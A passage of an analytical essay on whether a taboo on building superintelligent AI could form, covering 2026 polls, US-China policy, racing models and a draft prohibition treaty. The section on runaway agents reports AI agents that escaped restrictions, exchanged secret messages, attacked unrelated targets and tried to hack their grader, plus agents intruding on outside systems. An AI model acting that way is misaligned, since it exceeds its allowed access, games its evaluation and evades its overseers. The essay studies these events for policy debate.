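| Quinnipiac, September 24–27 | Whether companies should stop or slow "developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace or move faster | Stop 30%, slow down 47%, current pace 14%, faster 5% |
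| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | Whether AI technology is "developing too fast, not developing fast enough", or about right | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, not fast enough 8% |
| Bryson Gillette, late September | Whether companies should build AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything | Opposed 58% |
| The Economist/YouGov, October 2–5 | "Do you think artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" | Too quickly 71%, right pace 21%, too slowly 1% |

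CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* summed up its poll result as a wish to slow development but not stop it. People can trade a preference about pace against other things they want. People who hold a taboo, such as the one against cannibalism, reject the act entirely, however slowly or rarely it happens. In the CBS poll, only the 12 percent who said companies should stop might hold a taboo, and some of them probably want a temporary halt.

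The share who chose "stop" was much higher in the Quinnipiac poll, at 30 percent. The two polls surveyed different samples in different weeks, but the wording could explain a good part of the gap, because Quinnipiac offered a stop that would last only until someone could evaluate the systems' safety. More people seem willing to accept a halt when they know how it would end.

The Bryson Gillette survey comes closest to asking about the act that campaigners want to stigmatize, and 58 percent is a majority. But 61 percent of the same voters thought humans would keep little or no control over such AI, so many may object only because of the danger and would stop objecting if it went away. In the Future of Life Institute's own poll, 64 percent said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, went further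 and said that 95 percent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have reached that figure by subtracting the 5 percent who supported unregulated development, but many people who want regulation may also want their country to win that race.

US voters' opinions on pausing or stopping AI vary too much with the question asked to be firm convictions yet. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) appeared a week before CBS found only 12 percent in favor of stopping.

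None of these questions tested whether opposition would survive a change in the benefits. A pollster could test this using the method from Baron and Leshner's interviews on protected values, asking opponents whether they would still object if scientists agreed that the system was safe, and then whether they would object if it could also cure most cancers. Those who said yes to both would be the core of a possible taboo, and their number matters more to whether one could form than the 71 percent who find progress too quick.

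Opponents of general AI can draw on existing morals. Most people think it wrong to gamble with other people's lives without asking them, which is Aguirre's complaint. But that principle allows small risks for good reasons, such as letting people drive past schools if they slow down. It therefore supports safety rules and public consent for AI more directly than it supports a ban. Religious objections to creating a mind could support an absolute ban, but so far they have played a modest part in the campaign.

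Finnemore and Sikkink report a view that norms spread best when they protect innocent people from bodily harm and the chain from cause to harm is short. A norm against land mines meets both conditions. Years of further work, several companies and someone else's decision to deploy the system may separate a training run from a death, so the engineers who start the run can easily feel that they have hurt no one.

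### Washington and Beijing

Trump told the United Nations on September 22, 2026, that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was well ahead of China and would stay there. He also repeated his opposition to what he calls a globalist scheme to control AI. About a week earlier, he had told reporters that the country could have guardrails, but he blamed "negative forces" for the calls to slow down. In the terms of the repeated game, Trump was claiming that T, the payoff from defecting while others cooperate, is enormous, and Miotti and Browne have to persuade him that it is negative.

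His government has restricted particular models for security reasons. In 2026 it used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's two most advanced models, which forced the company to disable both temporarily. The White House also published an accord encouraging independent evaluators inside AI companies, and agreed with China on a hotline for reporting incidents. Amodei welcomes both steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). They manage the risks of the AI race, but the government still intends to win it.

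China's government talks more readily about international control. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organization for cooperation on AI, and the next month his government set out a plan to spread AI through most of the Chinese economy by 2030. Neither the proposal nor the plan commits China to stop short of superintelligence. The United States and China have agreed on one narrow limit. In November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and neither government had wanted to give AI that decision.

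Each side's position supports the other's. Casar said that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a pause at home unless other countries agree to one. Sanders replied that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, but those two governments were limiting weapons they already had in excess. The bill is unlikely to pass Congress. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which wants an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi, praised the sponsors but declined to endorse their ban.

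The nuclear taboo took more than a decade to form, despite years of opposition from Eisenhower's government. Its campaigners had that time because each president only had to leave existing weapons unused for another year. A taboo on building general AI would have to take hold before anyone builds it, and in September Amodei was worrying about what AI might be able to do in six to twelve months.

The land mine campaign won a treaty without the United States, and supporters of a ban on superintelligence could try the same. Miotti counts more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers who have warned of the danger and called for binding limits, but their support does not commit their governments. Mines also did most of their harm in countries that could join the treaty without American help. If only American and Chinese companies can build superintelligence, a treaty signed by a hundred other countries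 would not directly restrain them. It could still start a stigma by making the builders look like outlaws.

### Runaway agents as a founding shock

Erin Dumbacher of the Council on Foreign Relations doubts that states will control general AI strictly. In *The Path of Most Resistance* (2025), she contrasts technologies that do direct physical damage, several of which are subject to binding treaties, with information technologies such as the internet and automation, which have at best informal rules. Leaders feel little urgency about technologies whose harms are invisible and whose uses are mostly civilian. She thinks general AI belongs with the information technologies and has had no disaster comparable to Hiroshima.

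Her comparison is useful, but damage is only part of the explanation. Aircraft destroyed cities, yet the resulting rules mostly concern civil aviation, and states banned biological weapons without a comparable disaster. It is also less clear now than in 2025 that AI will do harm only when a person directs it.

In July 2026 the public learned that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped their restrictions at OpenAI. More than 1,000 of them had found a way onto the internet and exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. One message read "Sacrifice rational." OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The episode is known as Hugging Face, after the company whose systems the agents broke into. Amodei writes that the agents attacked targets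 unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Anthropic and Meta have also admitted that their agents intruded on outside systems.

These incidents changed what some powerful people said. In 2023 Amodei thought a pause made little sense, but he now wants to slow down and cites the OpenAI incident as one of his two reasons. Sanders and Casar cite the same incident in arguing for their ban. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The incidents also match the campaigners' warnings unusually closely, since software that escapes its makers' control and coordinates to evade their rules is a small example of what the campaigners fear.

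The public's reaction is harder to judge. In a Fox News poll in January, before any of this came out, 59 percent of voters said AI was moving too quickly. The later figures of 64 and 71 percent came from different questions, so attitudes may have shifted a little or not at all. Nobody was hurt, so there are no pictures of victims, and the damage was small. People can also easily blame one careless company, which Amodei warns against.

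Accidents usually lead to safety rules. After the *Titanic* sank in 1912, governments required enough lifeboats for everyone and set up an ice patrol, and people kept crossing the Atlantic in liners. The *Hindenburg* fire of 1937 did end passenger travel by airship, partly because newsreels showed it to millions, but airplanes were about to replace airships anyway. The response to the AI incidents has so far been closer to the response to the *Titanic*, with evaluators, audits and a hotline. A ban would be more attractive if people believed they had a good substitute. The campaigners propose narrow AI tools, which they say can cure diseases without superintelligence. The companies reply that more general systems will cure more diseases.

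The effect of a shock also depends on how people interpret it. Most Americans approved of the atomic bombings at first, and Hiroshima became a symbol of what must never happen again only after years of campaigning. The 2026 incidents could acquire a similar meaning later, especially if something worse followed. Amodei imagines a swarm that takes over much of the internet and causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Such an attack might create a taboo, but it might equally persuade governments to take over the laboratories and build faster in secret, as frightened states often do with powerful weapons. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, argues against waiting for another warning, and he is surely right that a disaster large enough to convince everyone may be too large to recover from.

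### Users, builders and doubters

More than a billion people use AI, and to them the next model is a better version of something they already like. Nuclear weapons and nerve gas were never consumer products. People can accept one use of a technology and abhor another, as they do with cloning horses and cloning children, but the distinction in that case is obvious. With AI it would be harder to see, because the forbidden system would probably arrive as an upgrade to a product people already use.

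The people who build AI have high status. Hinton and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, won Nobel Prizes in 2024 for work on AI. Trump invited industry leaders to a summit in September 2026. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Miller expected a backlash to make AI researchers unwelcome at dinner, but there is little sign of that yet.

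Some employees of AI companies openly support the ban. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, endorsed it in his own name and said that the current path would most likely end in an existential catastrophe. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed it too. Both kept their jobs, which is a good sign for open argument. Objections from within a profession helped to stop mirror life, but the biologists who objected also gave up the work, while people who sign letters about AI mostly go on building it. They may have good reasons, such as making the systems safer from within, but their colleagues will find it hard to see the work as unthinkable while its critics still do it.

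Many builders also think that stopping would be wrong. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he writes that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits" or leaves it to authoritarian powers. In November he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman proposed limits on superintelligence later that month, with safeguards before each step up. The essay containing their proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also calls it "imperative" to keep building smarter AI.

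The belief that people will die if AI is delayed may be the most serious obstacle to a taboo, because it is a moral conviction. Campaigners can provoke disgust by saying that companies are risking lives for money. But an executive can answer that delay will also kill people, those with diseases AI could cure. This makes the question a tragic choice, and Tetlock found that such choices can overcome outrage. Advocates of gas and nuclear weapons made similar claims about saving soldiers, and sometimes they prevailed. The claim about AI is more appealing because AI would save civilians in every country. However, it does not show that saving them requires superintelligence rather than slower or narrower systems, and campaigners could press that point harder than they do.

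Some fierce critics of the industry don't want to join a campaign against superintelligence. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) argues that talk of a godlike future machine helps AI companies by making their leaders look indispensable and drawing attention away from present harms. His examples are the constant algorithmic surveillance of warehouse workers and automated weapons that target neighborhoods where Palestinians live. Karpf agrees that the race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and points out that Amodei called for a slower pace when his company was ahead.

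O'Sullivan is right that the loudest early warnings came from people building the systems. His explanation fits the 2026 campaign less well. Browne and the lawmakers have nothing to sell, and it would be strange for the companies to want a permanent ban with prison sentences. His criticism can still weaken the movement. People who think superintelligence is a marketing story have no reason to feel horror at it, and the harms they care about are the ones Miller expected to start a backlash. Campaigners could try to unite the two groups, but a warehouse worker can win less surveillance from an employer without anyone giving up the race to build general AI.

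## Would a taboo on general AI hold as the payoffs change?

Suppose a taboo on building general AI formed in time, and the governments and companies able to build it stopped considering the idea. Some would not need the taboo, because a leader who is sure that general AI would kill everyone has no selfish reason to build it. The taboo would have to restrain people who doubt the danger and expect the technology to make them rich or powerful.

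Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model how worried a state has to be before self-interest alone makes it hold back. Two states each either race toward superintelligence or pause. Racing makes a state more likely to get there first, but a state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of losing control of the system, which harms both. Winning safely is worth 1, and C measures how bad a loss of control would be on the same scale. Suppose the states are equally capable, the loser gets nothing, and both are fairly sure that superintelligence is possible. Racing against a state that pauses then raises the chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent, and the paper's formulas give these choices:

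| Cost of losing control, C | Best choice if the rival pauses | Best choice if the rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 1.6 | Race | Race |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Pause | Race |
| Above 8.9 | Pause | Pause |

A taboo would have to hold back states that put C below 1.6. It could also reassure states in the middle range, which want to pause only if their rivals do.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of C have been rising since 2023, citing open letters, polls and new AI safety institutes. This evidence is fairly weak, because governments founded those institutes while continuing to support their own AI companies. Two of the paper's seven authors also work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. The paper's model is less one-sided, since it allows for racing in many cases.

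### Four changes in the payoffs

| Change | Payoff-based model | Envelope game | Past cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The expected benefit rises | Restraint ends once the benefit is large enough | Restraint survives a brief rise but not a lasting one | Exposed states left the landmine treaty, but nuclear weapons stayed unused |
| Building gets cheaper | More actors can defect, and each gains more by it | Looking gets easier to hide | Few close parallels |
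| A rival seems to be building | States in the middle range race if they are suspicious enough | Not looking loses its point | States have usually followed |
| The danger seems solved | Restraint mostly ends | Restraint lasts only if rivals still fear losing | Mixed |

C measures how bad a catastrophe would be relative to the value of winning, so it falls as the prize grows. A state that estimates C at 2 will pause as long as its rival does. If winning comes to look twice as valuable, C falls to 1 and the state races.

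A state that never weighed the benefits of general AI would not notice a brief rise in them. But AI companies advertise their progress, so a government could learn that the benefits had grown without studying them. The payoff-based model and the envelope game therefore both predict that a large, lasting rise ends restraint, and differ mainly in how long that takes. The landmine withdrawals fit a delay of a few years. The nuclear taboo has lasted far longer, but conventional weapons improved over the same decades, so the advantage of using nuclear weapons may not have grown much.

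The cost of building AI is also falling. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty to halt work on superintelligence and on general AI that could automate AI research. It reports that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability has dropped about threefold each year. At that rate, and with no change in the price of computing, a system that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $4 million in five years, which thousands of companies could afford. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven.

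If many people could afford to build general AI, history would offer little guidance on whether a taboo would hold. Small nuclear weapons stayed unused, but only a handful of governments had them. The apocalyptic Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo could afford to make sarin, and in 1995 it released the gas in the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people. Nearly every government had accepted the norm against gas weapons by then, but it did not restrain the cult.

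The theories disagree most sharply about how a state would respond if it suspected a rival of building general AI. In the model, a state that puts C at 2 should race once it sees more than a 21 percent chance that its rival is racing. At a C of 4, it should wait until the chance exceeds 69 percent. A state with a real taboo would ignore these thresholds, much as people who abhor cannibalism would not practice it because others did. The envelope game gives less reason to expect restraint, because a player leaves the envelope shut to keep a partner's trust and has no trust to keep once the partner seems to be cheating. Suspicion also forces a government to study what its rival might gain.

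Here the historical record better fits the payoff-based account. Britain and France responded to German gas attacks in 1915 by using gas themselves. The United States built the atomic bomb largely because scientists feared that Germany would get one first. In late 1944 Allied investigators found that Germany was far from building a bomb, but the project went on, and only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left it for reasons of conscience. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders might one day weigh the risk of a covert project against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

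The United States and China have begun to talk about such fears. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan 2026) reports that Trump and Xi set up a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. A government could use such contacts to ask about a suspicious data center, but would have no way to check the answer.

In the last change, the danger comes to seem solved. If the risk of losing control falls from 15 percent to 1 percent and racing still brings the same gain in speed, the C needed to keep a state from racing against a paused rival rises from 1.6 to about 38. Restraint might continue as ordinary arms control, because other states would still object to being left behind, but fear of losing control of the AI would no longer support it.

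When the original reason for a norm weakened, some past norms weakened too and others held. Scientists set a safety condition for editing embryos, and companies are now trying to meet it. Opponents of whaling, by contrast, defended their ban on moral grounds even for species that were not endangered. A payoff-based model that counts only the danger would leave out that conviction, though the conviction did not stop the countries that most wanted to hunt.

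The danger may also seem solved when it isn't, and the most optimistic developer is likely to act first. As a made-up example, if each of ten developers independently had a 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding that its system was safe, there would be about a 40 percent chance that at least one did. A taboo would be most useful here, because it would stop a developer who sincerely believed the danger was gone.

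### What makes AI a harder case

Most proposals for a ban would let people keep using the AI they already have. The draft treaty would allow existing chatbots to keep running and encourage new systems for particular jobs, such as driving cars or discovering drugs. Everyone who used these systems would regularly get a hint of what a more general one could do. In the envelope game, this would be like being told every day what the envelope contains, without choosing to look.

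Permitted systems would also show that the forbidden one was feasible. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, halving states' uncertainty about whether they can build superintelligence, from 0.2 to 0.1 on the paper's scale, raises the C needed for a mutual pause from 0.8 to 1.6. But narrow systems might also reduce the temptation to build general AI by supplying most of its benefits, as good conventional weapons did for armies that gave up nuclear ones. That depends on whether narrow systems can cure the diseases and win the wars that people want general AI for, which is not yet known.

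Capability also grows by degrees. Fifty improvements of 5 percent each make a system more than eleven times better, though no single step stands out. An engineer who accepted last month's model will compare the new one with it and see little difference. Scher and colleagues respond by drawing the line early. Since nobody knows where the point of no return lies, their first article also forbids activities that "materially advance toward ASI", their abbreviation for artificial superintelligence. They would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a limit some widely used models had already exceeded by 2025. Inspectors could check that limit, but it is hard to imagine anyone feeling horror at a training run that exceeded it.

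*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a taboo that might be easier to feel. People would accept that general AI exists but would not let it do anything that affects a person without that person's consent. A robot acting on its own in a public street would visibly break that rule. But in the paper's scenario, the line between narrow and general AI is still "always a judgement call". The taboo would also let people build general AI, so it would not protect anyone from a system that escaped its makers.

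The most serious difficulty is that one secret defector may be enough to defeat the taboo. The norm against gas survived Ethiopia, Halabja and Damascus because other governments were still there to condemn the attacks and tighten the rules. Scher and colleagues compare their proposal with the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, which people generally count as a success even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired the bomb. They argue that with superintelligence, even one such failure would be too many. A builder that kept control of its system might become too powerful to punish, and if it lost control, there might be nobody left to punish it. Either way, a taboo would lose one of its main advantages over a convention, which is that people can go on holding it after someone breaks it.

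### Staff, whistleblowers and chips

A taboo can reach people that a treaty between governments does not. A state cannot build general AI unless engineers agree to work on it, officials approve the funding and, in most countries, investors provide the money. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employed about 5,000 technical staff in 2025, and that only hundreds of people were critical to the most advanced work. If a thousand people could lead such a project and nine in ten refused, a secret program would have to recruit from the remaining hundred.

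Those who joined a secret project might still have doubts and report it. Suppose the project employs 300 people, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them exposes it that year is about 26 percent. If a taboo raised each person's chance to one in a hundred, the chance of exposure would be 95 percent.

The Soviet biological weapons program is a reason to doubt this arithmetic. It stayed largely secret for years despite its huge staff, partly because anyone who talked risked prison. The draft treaty tries to lower that risk by offering whistleblowers and their families asylum and canceling any contract that forbids them to speak. These protections would help much less in a country that does not let its scientists travel.

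A taboo that makes staff harder to recruit has other limits. AI has begun to speed up its own development, so a secret project may need fewer people each year. The people who ignored the taboo would also tend to be those least worried about the danger, so they might take fewer precautions.

The need for chips makes it harder to build general AI in secret. The industry depends on the Taiwanese manufacturer that dominates advanced chips and on one Dutch company, ASML, for the machines that make them. The draft treaty would require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their top speed, these 16 chips would take about four years to reach the banned 10²⁴ operations. If inspectors found a larger hidden cluster, member states could sabotage or even bomb it as a last resort.

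Better training methods would weaken this protection, so the draft also bans research into more efficient training. That research would be much harder for inspectors to detect than a data center, because a few people with ordinary computers might be able to do it.

### Inspections, fines and payments

A treaty and a taboo can each make up for weaknesses in the other. A new norm needs years of repetition and professional training before people follow it without thinking. Treaty inspections can keep governments from defecting in the meantime by exposing breaches early. If the treaty lasted, young engineers would enter a profession in which nobody respectable worked on general AI.

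The norm could then restrain people whose work inspectors cannot see. Scher and colleagues think it would help to push dangerous research "outside of accepted social norms", since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. This seems right for a small group with a promising idea and an ordinary computer, where disapproving colleagues are probably a better safeguard than any inspector.

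Penalties can also weaken a norm. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) followed ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. After four weeks, six of the centers began charging parents 10 shekels, then about $2.70, for each child they collected at least ten minutes late. Late pickups at those six rose from an average of 8 per center each week to about 16 during the fine, and to nearly 19 in the four weeks after the centers dropped it. Lateness did not increase at the four centers without a fine.

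Parents may have felt bad about imposing on a teacher's kindness until the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. Or they may have feared a worse consequence, such as losing their child's place, and learned that they faced only a small fine. Gneezy and Rustichini could not tell which explanation was right. They accept that a large enough fine would deter people, and later studies have found that fines can reduce lateness, so fines can increase lateness but don't always do so.

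Both explanations could apply to an AI company. If an illegal training run brought a fine of $50 million and might earn billions, the company could budget for the fine. Its directors would also know from the published amount that nothing worse was coming. The company would find it harder to treat the loss of its chips or prison for its managers as a fee.

Payments for good behavior carry a similar risk. In a related experiment, Gneezy and Rustichini gave people a flat sum to answer 50 questions from an IQ test. Those offered a further 0.1 shekel for each correct answer did worse than those offered nothing extra. The draft treaty would let governments buy up chips and find other work for AI researchers. It cites a center founded in 1994 that employed former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful research. Paying scientists for other useful work does not put a price on the forbidden act, but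 paying a government every year not to build general AI would. The government would have reason to ask for more as the technology became more valuable.

### Making restraint visible to a rival

A government that had internalized the prohibition would still have to convince its rivals that it was complying. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a related problem, which is how the United States, if it had AI that could overpower other countries, could persuade them that it would not use it that way. If it could not persuade them, a frightened rival might attack first. The paper is about restraint in using powerful AI, but much of its analysis also applies to restraint in building it.

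They see two main obstacles. The gains from domination could outweigh penalties that look large today, and a country's intentions can change with its leaders or as power comes within reach. Spending money to show good intentions proves little, because a government that planned to dominate others would spend it too, having even more to gain from not being attacked before it is ready. A public promise is also weak evidence, since American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States benefited.

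A taboo on building general AI would ease some of these problems. A state that has not yet built it is not overwhelmingly powerful, so other states can still punish it. Voters who found building it abhorrent would also object regardless of who had received the promise. But a new leader could reject the taboo, and a rival would have to plan for that.

Patell and Guest consider two stronger measures, both speculative. A state could deposit assets that it would forfeit if it broke its word. It could also give what they call a foreclosure guarantee, by making the forbidden act very difficult or impossible. To guarantee how it will use AI, a state might build systems that reliably refuse to help attack other countries, but nobody knows how to build such systems or how to prove to a rival that they work. Guarantees against building AI are more practical because they can rely on hardware. Scher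 and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's chips, or could move key facilities to third countries.

Such measures would show what a state could do without showing what it thought was right. The draft treaty's checks on people would come closer to showing its beliefs. Inspectors could interview former AI researchers, track where they now worked, and place American and Chinese auditors inside organizations whose work was hard to distinguish from banned research. A government could coach a few scientists for an interview, but it would struggle to fake a whole profession's move into other work.

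A rival can be reassured without complete proof because, as Patell and Guest point out, reassurance only has to make a preventive attack look like the worse choice. Partial assurance can also be enough in the racing model, where a state that puts C at 4 keeps pausing even if it thinks there is a 60 percent chance that its rival is cheating.

### A prohibition that announces its own end

The draft treaty has no expiry date, but it is meant to end. Its possible conditions for lifting the ban include a years-long record of solving problems in controlling AI, agreement that the methods work, and a single project under global monitoring. The treaty's last stage is the safe creation of superintelligence. The 2025 statement on superintelligence, as quoted in *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), also demands a prohibition "not lifted before" its two conditions are met. Sanders and Casar's bill has no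 such conditions.

A conditional ban can attract more supporters than an absolute one. Maas's Verfassungsblog essay explains that people concerned with the very long term have generally wanted humanity to build advanced AI eventually, because they expect it to bring great wealth and help prevent other catastrophes. They would favor giving it up forever only if they thought safe control was extremely unlikely. An absolute ban would lose many of these people, and a government that believed the danger had passed would have no option except to leave the ban.

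Conditions also make a ban harder to internalize, because people can hardly treat an option as unthinkable while officials are working out when to take it. Hoffman and colleagues observe that even suggesting a prenuptial agreement can damage a relationship, because it shows that one partner is thinking about the downsides of staying. The draft treaty requires a review conference every three years, and scientists would have to keep studying whether anyone could build superintelligence safely.

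Biologists' experience with gene splicing supports this worry. In 1974, leading scientists called for a pause in some experiments that combined DNA from different species. In 1975, a conference at Asilomar, California, replaced the pause with safety guidelines. Scientists respected the pause, but they never came to see gene splicing as wrong, and it is now routine.

Yet people do internalize some conditional prohibitions. Doctors abhor experimenting on patients without their consent, though they may run the same experiment on patients who agree. They don't see this ban as temporary, because the wrong lies in acting without consent. Campaigners could similarly describe the wrong in AI as exposing everyone to a system that nobody has shown to be controllable. That prohibition would never expire, even if somebody eventually built general AI without violating it.

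The comparison with medicine fails because of who decides whether the condition is met. A patient gives or refuses consent, and the doctor cannot do it for them. With AI, the builders know most about whether a system is safe and gain most from saying that it is. If a company could certify its own system, it would be most tempted to do so when it stood to gain the most. The draft treaty would therefore let the United States and China each block any loosening of the rules.
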